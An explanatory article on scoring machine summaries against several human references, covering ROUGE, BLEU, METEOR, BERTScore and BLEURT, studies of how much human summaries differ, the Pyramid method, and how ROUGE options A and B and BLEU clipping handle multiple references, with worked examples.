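# Scoring summaries against several references with ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT

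## What is a reference-based metric, and which ones are in use?

A reference-based metric scores a machine-written text by its similarity to texts that people wrote for the same task. Researchers rely on such metrics in automatic summarisation. The summary being scored is the candidate. The summary it is compared with, usually written by a person, is the reference (researchers once called it a "model summary"), and all the references for one candidate form its reference set.

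Researchers adopted reference-based metrics to save human work. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation contests, would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. A program that compares word sequences takes minutes, and anyone can run it again after each change to a system. Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that by 2010 the field expected papers on machine translation to report BLEU scores and papers on summarisation to report ROUGE scores.

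Reference-based metrics all assume that the closer a candidate summary is to a human-written one, the better it is. Reference-free methods don't assume this, and judge the candidate alone or against the source text. Many of them now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, to grade summaries.

### Precision, recall and F-score

An example is the candidate "officers killed the gunman" and the reference "police killed the gunman on Monday". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word and a bigram is two consecutive words.

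Three of the candidate's four words also occur in the reference, which gives a unigram precision of 3/4, or 0.75. The same three words make up half of the reference's six, which gives a recall of 3/6, or 0.50. Precision falls when the candidate contains words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the candidate leaves out words that the reference has. A metric built on precision alone therefore favours short summaries even if they miss relevant details, as *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out. The F-score combines precision P and recall R:

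F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1 this is the F1 score, here 0.60. A larger β gives recall more weight. For some versions of ROUGE at DUC, Lin set β so high that only recall counted, while many later papers report F1. Two published scores with the same name may therefore measure different quantities.

The candidate scores lower on bigrams. It has three bigrams, the reference has five, and they share two, "killed the" and "the gunman". Precision is therefore 2/3 (0.67), recall is 2/5 (0.40) and F1 is 0.50.

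Word overlap gives no credit for "officers" when the reference says "police", although the two words mean much the same in this context. It can also miss a change in meaning. Lin gives the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference, so bigram overlap scores them equally, even though the second has the gunman killing the police.

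Suppose a second person had summarised the same event as "a gunman died when officers opened fire". The original candidate shares only "officers" and "gunman" with this reference. Its unigram F1 drops from 0.60 to 0.36 and its bigram F1 from 0.50 to zero, even though the candidate has not changed and both references are reasonable.

### Five common metrics

ROUGE counts the n-grams that a candidate summary and a reference share, and it originally emphasized recall. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses bigrams, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

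BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It measures n-gram precision and lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

METEOR, also originally a translation metric, aligns the individual words of the two texts. It counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and it takes word order into account.

BERTScore replaces words with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural language model uses to represent each word in its context. It matches words between the two texts by how similar their embeddings are, so "officers" and "police" can count as close.

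BLEURT is a version of BERT, an early language model, trained further on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give.

The metrics differ in scale as well as in method. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored summaries that four LLMs wrote for the same 100 news articles. On a scale of 0 to 100, the LLMs got between 89.7 and 90.1 on BERTScore but between 15.7 and 18.1 on ROUGE-2. The size of a score therefore isn't enough to tell whether a summary is good or bad. A ten-point gain may also mean a much larger improvement on BERTScore than on ROUGE-1.

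### How researchers judge a metric

Researchers ask two things of a metric. Its scores should agree with human ratings, and its verdicts should survive a change of references.

Researchers measure how well a metric agrees with human judges using correlation coefficients, which run from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). For example, if judges rate four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives the same summaries 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two summaries, and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8.

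- Pearson's r asks how nearly the two sets of numbers lie on a straight line. It multiplies each rating's distance from the average rating by the matching score's distance from the average score, adds up the products, and divides by the spread of both sets. Here r is 0.84.
- Kendall's tau ignores the size of the numbers and looks at order. It takes every pair of summaries, subtracts the number of pairs that the metric and the judges order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the total. The four summaries form six pairs, and only the middle two are in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.
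- Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of raw values. Here it is 0.80.

The same correlation formulas can be applied at two levels. At the instance level, each data point is one summary, and the correlation shows how well the metric distinguishes good summaries from bad ones. At the system level, each data point is a summarisation system, with its scores averaged over a dataset, and the correlation shows the same for systems. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores, so a metric can do well on systems and poorly on single summaries. Lin worked at the system level. For one DUC 2001 task, the data points were 12 systems, each with 149 judged summaries.

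The human ratings in Lin's data also depended on the choice of reference. Judges scored how much of a manual summary's content the candidate covered, and they consulted only one manual summary even where several existed.

To measure a metric's rank stability, Casola and colleagues drew a number of references at random for each document, ranked all systems by the metric's scores against those references, and repeated this 100 times. Rank stability is the average Kendall's tau between pairs of these rankings. A value near 1 means that the choice of references hardly affects how the metric ranks the systems.

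The meaning of such a figure depends on the number of systems. With four systems and no ties, tau can take only seven values, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.67. With 20 systems, the same swap lowers it by about 0.01.

A metric can rank systems consistently across reference sets without agreeing with human ratings. For example, counting the words in the candidate would give perfectly stable rankings, because the count does not depend on the references, but it would be a poor measure of summary quality. A metric may also track human ratings fairly well on average over many reference sets and yet rank systems differently with each set, so the average is of little use to a researcher who has only one.

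### Datasets with several references

Most summarisation datasets provide only one reference per text, including CNN/Daily Mail (a large collection of news articles) and XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries), which are among the most popular. Research on reference choice therefore often relies on the same few smaller collections with several references per text.

| Dataset | Texts | References for each |
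|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11: one scraped, ten crowd-written |
| GUMSum | 48 documents in 12 genres | 5 |
| DUC 2004 Task 1 | 489 news articles | 4 for most |
| TAC 2008 | 48 topics, each a set of news articles | 4 |

SummEval takes its articles from CNN/Daily Mail. One reference for each article is the set of highlights that the news site printed with it, and crowd workers wrote the other ten. When Casola and colleagues scored the highlights against the ten crowd-written summaries, the highlights ranked below every machine system on the n-gram metrics in all cases but one. Critics had already complained that the highlights contain extraneous facts and pointers to other articles.

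*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is so useful because it collected ratings of machine summaries from both experts and crowd workers. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences hang together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters). A metric can track one of these qualities but not another. Later papers differ slightly on the size of the collection. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) counts 1,700 summaries from 17 models, while Casola and colleagues use 16. All of these models predate LLMs.

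GUMSum covers genres beyond news. Its writers followed general and genre-specific guidelines that asked for summaries that could substitute for the source, and the references average about 290 characters. Casola and colleagues later hired three Master's students in computational linguistics to rate the output of four LLMs and the five human summaries on SummEval's four criteria, without knowing which was which. With only four systems, the dataset gives more evidence about individual summaries than about system rankings.

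The DUC 2004 references are far shorter. The guidelines capped them at 75 characters and allowed lists of keywords as well as sentences, so the average reference is about 12 words, roughly the length of a headline. A single different word choice has a large effect on the score of such a short text, and results from this dataset may not carry over to summaries of normal length.

The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) continued the DUC series. Systems at TAC 2008 had to summarise a group of related articles, so the four references for a topic differ in both wording and the articles they draw on.

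### Which metrics researchers use

Casola and colleagues surveyed 2023 and 2024 papers from the language technology conferences ACL, EMNLP and INLG. They searched for titles with a word beginning with "summar", discarded papers on other subjects, and checked which metrics the rest used. Of these, 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. Both figures are slightly low because some of the papers evaluated no machine output. When researchers used an LLM as a judge, they did so without references in 66% of cases.

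*Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a newer and much larger count, found a similar pattern in 14,171 papers from ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG between 2020 and 2025. Three LLMs extracted the evaluation methods from each paper, a fourth checked the results, and human annotators verified a sample. The main analysis covers 3,334 papers, and in the 734 on summarisation, ROUGE is again the most used metric and BERTScore the second. Across all text-generation tasks, BLEU appears in 2,384 papers, ROUGE in 1,838 and BERTScore in 886. METEOR and BLEURT are not in the top ten, where the tenth metric appears in 247 papers.

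Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, read 110 papers from 2023 by hand and recorded 95 uses of BLEU, 92 of ROUGE, 40 of BERTScore, 27 of METEOR and 10 of BLEURT. One paper can account for several uses, since it can report several versions of a metric.

*A systematic review of long document summarization methods* (Gana, Allende-Cid and colleagues, 2025), which covers 113 studies, describes a shift from ROUGE, which measures word overlap, towards measures of meaning such as BERTScore. The conference counts suggest that researchers are adding these measures to ROUGE more than replacing it. Papers in neighbouring fields also combine metrics. For example, *Context Matters* (November 2026), on summarising computer code, reports BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore together and adds an LLM judge to offset their weaknesses.

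Few authors explain why they chose a metric. Schmidtová and colleagues found no rationale for 77% of the metric uses they recorded, and for another 10% the stated reason was that earlier work had done the same. In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, two annotators checked whether 50 papers stated which quality each metric was supposed to measure. They agreed only moderately, so the shares are rough, but both found such a statement for 11% of the uses of ROUGE and for none of the uses of BERTScore or METEOR. Papers that did name a quality for ROUGE variously gave relevance, reuse of the source's text, or grammar and redundancy.

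## How different are good summaries of the same text?

People who summarise the same text pick different facts, and they word the same facts differently. Each difference lowers a summary's score when another of the summaries is used as its reference.

### Same events, different words

NIST, the US standards agency that ran the DUC contests, had several people summarise the same sets of about ten news articles. *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) compared pairs of these summaries by dividing the number of distinct words found in both by the number found in either. The average over 20 pairs was 0.15 for 50-word summaries and 0.20 for 200-word summaries. If two summaries have equally large vocabularies, 0.20 means that each shares a third of its distinct words with the other, including words like "the" and "of". Only six of the 20 shorter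 pairs shared any three-word sequence, so a metric that counted trigrams would have given the other 14 a score of zero.

The pair of 50-word summaries with the most words in common described the Exxon Valdez oil spill. One writer put the spill at 8.4 million gallons and mentioned the criminal charges against Exxon. The other put it at 11.3 million gallons and gave the cost of the cleanup and the length of beach that stayed oily. The pair with the fewest words in common described crashes of US military aircraft. One writer explained in general terms how the press reports crashes and how often investigations follow, while the other listed crashes by year and type of aircraft.

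Wording varies even when summaries report the same fact. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) shows extracts from six people's summaries of an industrial espionage case between General Motors and Volkswagen. All six reported that the manager José Ignacio López went from one company to the other, but one wrote of his "hiring", another of his "recruitment", and others that he "left" or "moved". Readers would see the same fact in each, but a metric that matches words would match little beyond the names.

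### Fifty summaries of one article

Summarizing one article should leave less room for choice than summarizing ten. In *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), van Halteren and Teufel put the average word overlap between pairs of single-article summaries from DUC 2002 at about 47%. To see how much the content also differs, they collected 50 summaries, each about 100 words long, of a 600-word BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Forty of the writers were Dutch students and ten were researchers with native or near-native English.

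Van Halteren and Teufel broke each summary into "factoids", the smallest pieces of information that distinguish one summary from another. "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. They split a statement only when some summary contains one part without the other. If the summaries always gave the suspect's nationality and sex together, the two would count as one factoid.

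Each summary contained 32 to 55 factoids, and the whole collection contained 256. Van Halteren and Teufel built consensus summaries from the factoids that a given share of the writers included.

| Share of writers who included each factoid | Factoids | Words in the consensus summary |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 |
| At least 90% | 5 | 6 |
| At least 75% | 11 | 20 |
| At least 50% | 19 | 47 |
| At least 30% | 45 | 104 |

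All 50 summaries shared only three factoids, which together amount to "Fortuyn was murdered". To reach 100 words, the consensus summary had to include facts that up to seven in ten writers left out. The writers also didn't fall into clear groups, so picking one reference from each group couldn't solve this disagreement.

Some of this variety was not a legitimate choice of content, since 87 of the 256 factoids were not in the article. Writers added some from their own knowledge and others because they misread the article, such as the false statement that the police arrested the suspect at the scene. Human references can therefore contain errors, and a candidate summary loses credit for omitting them.

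### How many references give a stable ranking?

Van Halteren and Teufel had too few machine summaries of the article to rank, so they ranked the human ones. They took one summary as the reference, ordered all 50 by the factoids each shared with it, and repeated this with another reference. The Spearman correlation between two such rankings averaged only 0.20 and ranged from −0.51 to 0.85, so a summary could easily rank near the top with one reference and near the bottom with another.

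They then replaced the single reference with a consensus summary built from several. Two consensus summaries, each built from ten summaries drawn from the 50, gave rankings that correlated at 0.53. The correlation reached 0.80 with 45 summaries and 0.90 with 95 (they drew with repeats, so a sample could exceed 50). The ten researchers' summaries were more consistent, with samples of ten giving 0.74, against 0.55 to 0.63 for ten students. The better-known estimate, that 30 to 40 summaries of the researchers' quality would bring the correlation to about 0.90, is an extrapolation from these ten writers and one article.

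A second article, Teufel and van Halteren's *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* (2004), lowered the estimate to 20 to 30 references. They used 20 human summaries of a report on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and ranked 16 machine summaries along with the human ones. They no longer used a consensus summary and instead gave each factoid one point for every reference that contained it. Rankings from two single references correlated at 0.48 on average, and rankings from two sets of ten at 0.76. The correlation passed 0.90 at 19 references. They called the ranking from ten references "almost random", which is too strong for a correlation of 0.76, although the scores of individual summaries did vary widely.

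### The Pyramid method

Few projects can pay for 20 references per text. The Pyramid method needs far fewer, according to its inventors. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed breaking the references into content units, each no longer than a clause, and weighting each unit by the number of writers who included it. In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers reported that two Libyans were accused of it, so that unit has weight 4. Three of them dated the indictment to 1991, so that unit has weight 3. Units of equal weight form a tier, and the tiers form a pyramid, with the few units that everyone included at the top and the many that only one writer included at the base.

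The score of a candidate is

P = D / Max

where D is the sum of the weights of its units and Max is the highest sum that a summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid from four writers has two units of weight 4 and four units of weight 3. The best possible summary with four units takes both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, so Max is 14. There are six ways to choose those two, and six summaries with different content therefore score a perfect 1. A candidate with one unit of weight 4, one of weight 3, one of weight 1 and one that no reference contains has D = 8 and scores 0.57.

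To find out how many references the method needs, Nenkova and Passonneau took three topics from DUC 2003, each with four human summaries, and had students write six more for each. Four summaries of a topic contained 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten contained about 60. With a single reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference.

They treated the scores from nine references as correct and counted two summaries as equal if their scores differed by less than 0.06. With fewer references, the method could find a difference between equal summaries, miss a real difference, or rank the worse summary higher. The table gives the probability of any of these errors, the probability of a reversal for pairs that really differ, and the average Spearman correlation with the nine-reference ranking of five summaries.

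| References | Any error | Reversed order | Correlation with nine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that four or five references best balance stable scores against the labour of annotation. The perfect correlation in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an average of only three cases, and all five references were among the nine that defined the correct ranking, which made some agreement inevitable.

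This also explains much of the gap between their estimate and that of Teufel and van Halteren, who used a harder test that compared two separately drawn sets of references. Weighting doesn't explain the gap, because by then both teams gave more credit to information that more writers had included. Both estimates come from very little material, two articles in one case and three topics in the other, but both indicate that scoring against a single reference ranks individual summaries badly.

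Both teams also checked whether counting words could replace the manual analysis. Van Halteren and Teufel found a rank correlation of 0.45 between scores from shared words and scores from shared factoids, and one summary rose from 42nd place to 4th when they counted words instead of factoids. Nenkova and Passonneau compared a ROUGE-style unigram score with the nine-reference pyramid score. The correlation was 0.12 when the unigram score used one reference and at most 0.35 when it used more. Extra references therefore helped the word-based score much less than they helped the pyramid.

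### Can many texts make up for a single reference?

Researchers who compare systems care about averages over a whole dataset, where chance effects of individual references may cancel out. Harman and Over provide the main evidence for this. For 20 DUC 2001 topics, a judge scored the systems' summaries by how much they covered of each of two additional human references. For 50-word summaries, switching references changed a single summary's score by an average of 48% of the higher score. But each system's median score over all topics was similar with either set of references, with a Pearson correlation of 0.64 across the 12 systems.

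Agreement was closer in a DUC 2003 task with 30 topics, where four people each wrote a reference and judged the summaries against it. Correlations between the system scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. Harman and Over concluded that system rankings stay fairly constant over dozens of topics, but they called their experiments too small to be conclusive and warned against relying on scores for any single topic. Several systems can also change places in the ranking when the correlation is 0.64.

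These were human judgements, and people can recognise a paraphrase. Harman and Over found little relation between how many words two references shared and how far the coverage scores differed, and suspected that the judges were responding to content rather than wording. ROUGE can't do this, and they left open how the number of references affects ROUGE. Teufel and van Halteren also objected that averaging over many texts ranks systems but doesn't show developers which facts their system leaves out.

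NIST scored three human summaries of each DUC 2003 topic against a fourth. When Nenkova and Passonneau plotted the results, they saw "an apparently random relation of summarizers to each other", and inferred that the scores could not be used to distinguish a good summariser from a bad one, or one system from another.

Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, also from 2004, redrew the plot with a letter for each writer. No writer had covered all 30 topics, so their averages were not comparable, and NIST had mixed the writers to keep any one of them from biasing the results. The plot also contained no systems, so it could not show whether the scores separated them. Still, one writer, H, beat another, J, on all three topics they shared and came first on eight of nine topics overall.

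Lin left open whether this was statistically significant. If all writers were equally good, the chance that a given writer would come first among three on at least eight of nine topics would be about one in a thousand, and the chance that any of the ten writers would do so would be about one in a hundred. The scores therefore probably partly reflect skill. Lin still agreed with Nenkova and Passonneau that one set of documents can have several very different, equally valid summaries.

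### What human summaries score against each other

Human summaries differ so much that they score poorly against one another, even when people do the scoring. *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (Nenkova, 2005) reports average coverage for one DUC 2004 task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight human writers scored between 0.38 and 0.50 against another person's summary. The best system scored 0.30, so the scores still separated people from machines.

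Some summaries deserve their low scores. Nenkova prints two people's summaries of the same hurricane articles. One does little more than list storms with places and years, while the other explains what makes hurricanes more frequent and why the damage is growing. In Nenkova's view, the list shows how an unusual strategy can produce a worse summary.

In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues compared newer collections by measuring how similar pairs of human summaries of the same document are in three ways:

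- Lexical similarity is the overlap in distinct n-grams.
- Syntactic similarity is the same overlap computed on parts of speech, such as noun or verb.
- Semantic similarity is the closeness of the embeddings of the two summaries.

Summaries in SummEval and DUC 2004 were less alike than those in GUMSum on all three measures. Casola and colleagues suspect that GUMSum's strict guidelines made its summaries more uniform. Across the datasets, summaries resembled each other more in syntax than in words or meaning, which is partly to be expected because there are far fewer parts of speech than words. Summaries by different LLMs varied less than human ones.

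They also scored each human summary against all the others for the same document, using the mean version of ROUGE-L. The average score out of 100 was 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC 2004, and scores for the same document often differed widely. The DUC 2004 average may be lower partly because its summaries are short.

The three student judges gave GUMSum's human summaries average ratings of 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 on SummEval's four criteria, so a ROUGE-L score in the high twenties is roughly what a well-regarded human summary gets on this dataset. A candidate with that score may be good or bad, because a summary can lose the same number of points by choosing other sensible facts, wording the same facts differently, or getting them wrong.

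## How do ROUGE and BLEU score a summary against several references?

ROUGE originally measured n-gram recall, and BLEU measures n-gram precision. When a text has several references, both metrics must merge them or choose among them. BLEU does this in one way, apart from a detail about length, while ROUGE does it in several ways, and its inventor's descriptions conflict.

The following example is small enough to work through by hand:

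- Candidate: "police shot the gunman"
- R1: "police killed the gunman"
- R2: "the gunman was shot by police"
- R3: "officers shot the armed man"

### ROUGE-N and the pooled formula

Lin defined ROUGE-N, the version of ROUGE for n-grams of length n, as

ROUGE-N = Σ_S Σ_g match(g, S) / Σ_S Σ_g count(g, S)

Here S is each reference in turn, and g is each different n-gram in that reference. count(g, S) is the number of times g occurs in S, and match(g, S) is the number of those occurrences that the candidate can match. If a reference has "the" twice and the candidate has it once, the match count is 1. Lin's wording, "maximum number", is easy to misread. *Résumé abstractif à partir d'une transcription audio* (2025), a French paper on summarising audio transcripts, gives the rule more plainly as the minimum of g's counts in the reference and the candidate.

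The formula pools the references by dividing the total number of matches across them by their total length. In the example, the candidate shares three words with R1, four with R2 and two with R3, and the references have 15 words in total, so pooled ROUGE-1 recall is 9/15, or 0.60.

| | Words in reference | Shared words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
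| R2 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| R3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| All three, pooled | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Pooling gives more weight to words that appear in more references. The word "the" occurs in all three references and adds 3 to the numerator, while "police", "shot" and "gunman" each occur in two and add 2. A word that only one writer used, such as "killed", would add 1. Lin found this reasonable, since people normally prefer a summary close to what several writers agree on. Lin also approved of the denominator growing, because each new reference widens the range of acceptable summaries, and evaluators can steer the evaluation by choosing which kinds of reference to add.

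The Pyramid method weights facts in a similar way, but it divides by the best score that a summary of the same size could reach, while ROUGE-N divides by the total number of n-grams in all the references. Each of the other words in the three references occurs only once, so no four-word candidate could score more than 0.60 here. A candidate would need all the words of all three references to reach 1. This is another reason ROUGE scores for good summaries look low.

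### The best single reference

Just after presenting the pooled formula, Lin writes that it has so far covered only the case of one reference, although the formula sums over a set of references and Lin has just discussed adding more. For several references, Lin then gives a different rule, which scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the highest score:

ROUGE-N (several references) = max_i ROUGE-N(r_i, candidate)

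Here r_i is the i-th reference. (Lin writes "argmax", which strictly means the reference with the highest score, not the score itself.) Under this rule, the candidate's ROUGE-1 recall is 0.75, its score against R1.

The two rules in Lin's paper can rank the same two candidates differently. Suppose another system writes "police killed the gunman", which matches R1 word for word. Its best recall is 1.00, against 0.75 for "police shot the gunman". But its pooled recall is 8/15, or 0.53, against 0.60, because "killed" occurs in one reference and "shot" in two.

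Which reference is best also depends on whether the program compares them by recall or F1. In the example, R1 gives the highest recall, 0.75, but R2 gives the highest F1 because it contains all four of the candidate's words. A program that picks the reference by F1, as TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* does by default, would choose R2 and report a recall of 0.67.

Later papers repeat different parts of the original. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) prints both the pooled formula and the maximum without noting that they give different results. *Résumé abstractif à partir d'une transcription audio* gives the mean of the separate scores. *Multi-document Summarization via Deep Learning Techniques* (2020) gives the jackknife, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score against the rest, and averages those best scores. Lin's paper describes this as the method in the ROUGE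 software. Because these papers give four ways of computing the same metric, citing Lin for "ROUGE with several references" does not identify which one a paper used.

### ROUGE-L

Lin's name for the series of shared words that ROUGE-L looks for is the longest common subsequence (LCS). For a reference sentence X of m words and a candidate sentence Y of n words,

Recall = LCS(X, Y) / m

Precision = LCS(X, Y) / n

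ROUGE-L is the F-score of this precision and recall. It is never higher than the F-score for single words, because it counts only the shared words that appear in the same order.

ROUGE-L uses word order to distinguish Lin's candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", which tie on ROUGE-2. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", they score 0.75 and 0.50. But ROUGE-L counts only one common subsequence, so "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.50, even though it contains two matching stretches, "the gunman" and "police killed". Lin's package also includes ROUGE-W, which gives extra weight to consecutive matches, and ROUGE-S, which counts every pair of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, at any distance. ROUGE-S separates the two candidates that tie on ROUGE-L, giving "the gunman police killed" 0.33 and "the gunman kill police" 0.17.

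In the running example, the candidate's ROUGE-L F1 is 0.75 against R1, 0.40 against R2 and 0.44 against R3. R2 gives the lowest ROUGE-L score even though it gave the highest ROUGE-1 score. R2 contains all the candidate's words, but its passive voice puts "the gunman" before "shot" and "police", so the longest common subsequence is only "the gunman".

For summaries of more than one sentence, Lin did not simply join the sentences into one long string. The program takes each reference sentence, finds its LCS with every candidate sentence, and counts all the words of the reference sentence that at least one of these subsequences covers. Lin calls this the union LCS. With u reference sentences r_1 to r_u, a candidate C, m words in the whole reference and n in the whole candidate,

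Recall = Σ_i LCS∪(r_i, C) / m

Precision = Σ_i LCS∪(r_i, C) / n

Suppose the reference is the single sentence "police killed the gunman on Monday" and the candidate has two sentences, "the gunman died on Monday" and "police shot him". The LCS with the first candidate sentence is "the gunman on Monday", and with the second it is "police". Their union covers five of the reference's six words, so recall is 0.83, precision is 5/8 (0.63) and F1 is 0.71. If the program treated the candidate as one string, "police" would come after the other matching words, so the LCS would be only four words long and F1 would drop to 0.57. Because of the union, ROUGE-L depends on the order of words within a sentence but not on the order of the candidate's sentences.

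Lin contrasts the union with a similar measure in MEAD, an older summarisation system, which counts only the single best match for each sentence. MEAD would count four matching words in the reference sentence here instead of five. ROUGE-L forms the union only over the candidate's sentences, separately for each reference, so it never combines parts of different references. Lin applies the same best-score rule to ROUGE-L as to ROUGE-N.

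### Options A and B in the ROUGE software

Most researchers compute scores with an existing program, so its settings matter more than the formulas in the paper. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005), the software's README file, describes two options for handling several references, available from version 1.5. Option A, the default, averages over the references, and option B uses the best match among them.

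Lin recommends option A for summaries, and option B for translation and for questions that ask for a definition. In translation, matching one reference is enough. Lin recommends option A for summaries because several different but equally good ones are likely to exist. That could also support option B, since a candidate that closely matches one good summary should be good too. Lin's argument for consensus strengthens the case for option A. Translators of a sentence have to convey the same content, so their versions differ mostly in wording, and a match with any of them shows that the content is right. Writers of summaries also choose different facts, so a close match with one summary may only show that the system made the same unusual choice as its writer.

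The README also says that versions before 1.5 used the average, which contradicts the 2004 paper's statement that the software took the best score within each jackknife set. This makes ROUGE scores from those years hard to reconstruct from the documentation alone.

"Average" could mean either the mean of the separate scores or one score computed from the pooled counts. The output of the official Perl script shows which one option A computes. *ROUGE Metric*, a Python package that can also run the script, prints the script's results for two short documents with two references each. The script reports an average and a 95% confidence interval, which it finds by repeatedly drawing documents at random with replacement. With only two documents, a draw often picks the same one twice, so the ends of the interval are the two documents' own scores.

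| ROUGE-1 recall | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled counts | 8/13 = 0.615 | 8/19 = 0.421 |
| Mean of the two scores | 0.607 | 0.428 |
| Best of the two scores | 0.714 | 0.556 |
| Output of the script | 0.61538 | 0.42105 |

The output matches the pooled counts exactly, which rules out the other two methods, at least for ROUGE-1. Option A is therefore the pooled formula and option B is the best-score rule, both from Lin's 2004 paper.

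The difference between pooling and taking the mean is usually small. Pooled recall is an average of the separate recalls weighted by reference length, so it equals the plain mean when all references are equally long. In the running example, pooled recall is 0.60 and the plain mean is 0.61. The two would also have been close at DUC, where the task set the length of the summaries. When writers choose their own length, pooling gives long references more weight than short ones. Precision is the same either way because every reference is compared with the same candidate.

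The script pools counts only within one document. By default, it scores a whole dataset by averaging the documents' scores, so each document counts equally. In the two-document example, this gives a recall of 0.518. Another setting counts every word equally instead, which would give 16/32, or 0.50.

### Why recall needs a length limit

Until version 1.5, the ROUGE program reported only recall. Adding words to a candidate can never lower its recall. *What is ROUGE and how it works for evaluation of summarization tasks* compares the candidate "the cat was found under the bed" with the reference "the cat was under the bed". All six words of the reference occur in the candidate, so recall is 1 despite the extra word "found". A system that returned the whole article would therefore score very well.

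Using several references makes this worse. A candidate that joins R1, R2 and R3 has 15 words and repeats itself twice, but its recall is 1 under both option A and option B. "Police shot the gunman" gets only 0.60 or 0.75, depending on the option.

DUC avoided the problem by limiting the length of summaries. When every system has the same space, adding one word means dropping another, so recall measures how well a system used the space. Lin explains in the README that this is why recall was enough at DUC, and that precision and F-scores are useful when nobody enforces a length. Version 1.5 therefore reports all three. Its F-score weights recall and precision according to a parameter called alpha. The default of 0.5 weights them equally, which corresponds to β = 1 in the usual formula, and an alpha of 0 leaves only recall.

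The F-score corrects the ranking in the example. The 15-word candidate shares four words with R1, six with R2 and five with R3, so its pooled precision is 15/45, or 0.33, and its F1 is 0.50. The four-word candidate scores higher, with an F1 of 0.67.

Users can also make the program cut every candidate after a fixed number of words or bytes. With a four-word limit, the 15-word candidate becomes "police killed the gunman", and its pooled recall falls from 1 to 0.53. The same limit applies to every system, but it penalises those that put important facts late. The program cuts only the candidate, so long references still add to the denominator. ROUGE-1 recall after a 75-byte cut is not comparable with ROUGE-1 recall on full summaries.

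### BLEU joins matches from different references

BLEU starts from precision. Lin and Hovy (2003), in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, give the formula as

p_n = Σ clipped matches / Σ n-grams in the candidate

where both sums run over all candidates in the test set. Clipping stops a candidate from earning credit by repeating a word. Without it, "the the the the" would have a perfect unigram precision, since every one of its words occurs in a reference. BLEU therefore limits the credit for an n-gram to the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. Each of the three references contains "the" once, so the limit is one, and the precision of "the the the the" is 1/4. The limit does not rise to three because there are three references.

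BLEU does not look for the closest reference. It checks each n-gram of the candidate against all of them, and as Lin and Hovy point out, the matches can come from different references. The candidate "police shot the gunman" has three bigrams:

| Bigram | R1 | R2 | R3 | Credit in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "police shot" | no | no | no | 0 |
| "shot the" | no | no | yes | 1 |
| "the gunman" | yes | yes | no | 1 |

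Each reference contains only one of the three bigrams, so ROUGE-2 precision is 1/3 against each, and pooling, averaging or taking the best all give 1/3. BLEU's bigram precision is 2/3, because it matches "shot the" in R3 and "the gunman" in R1 or R2.

BLEU also doesn't give extra credit for n-grams that several references share. It counts a match on "the gunman" once, although two references contain the phrase, while pooled ROUGE-2 counts it twice. A candidate that copies R1 exactly therefore gets a perfect BLEU score, but its ROUGE-1 recall under option A is 0.53.

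This is an advantage for summaries, because a good candidate may include one fact that only the first writer mentioned and another that only the second did. BLEU gives credit for both, whereas the best-score version of ROUGE credits only the matches with one writer's summary.

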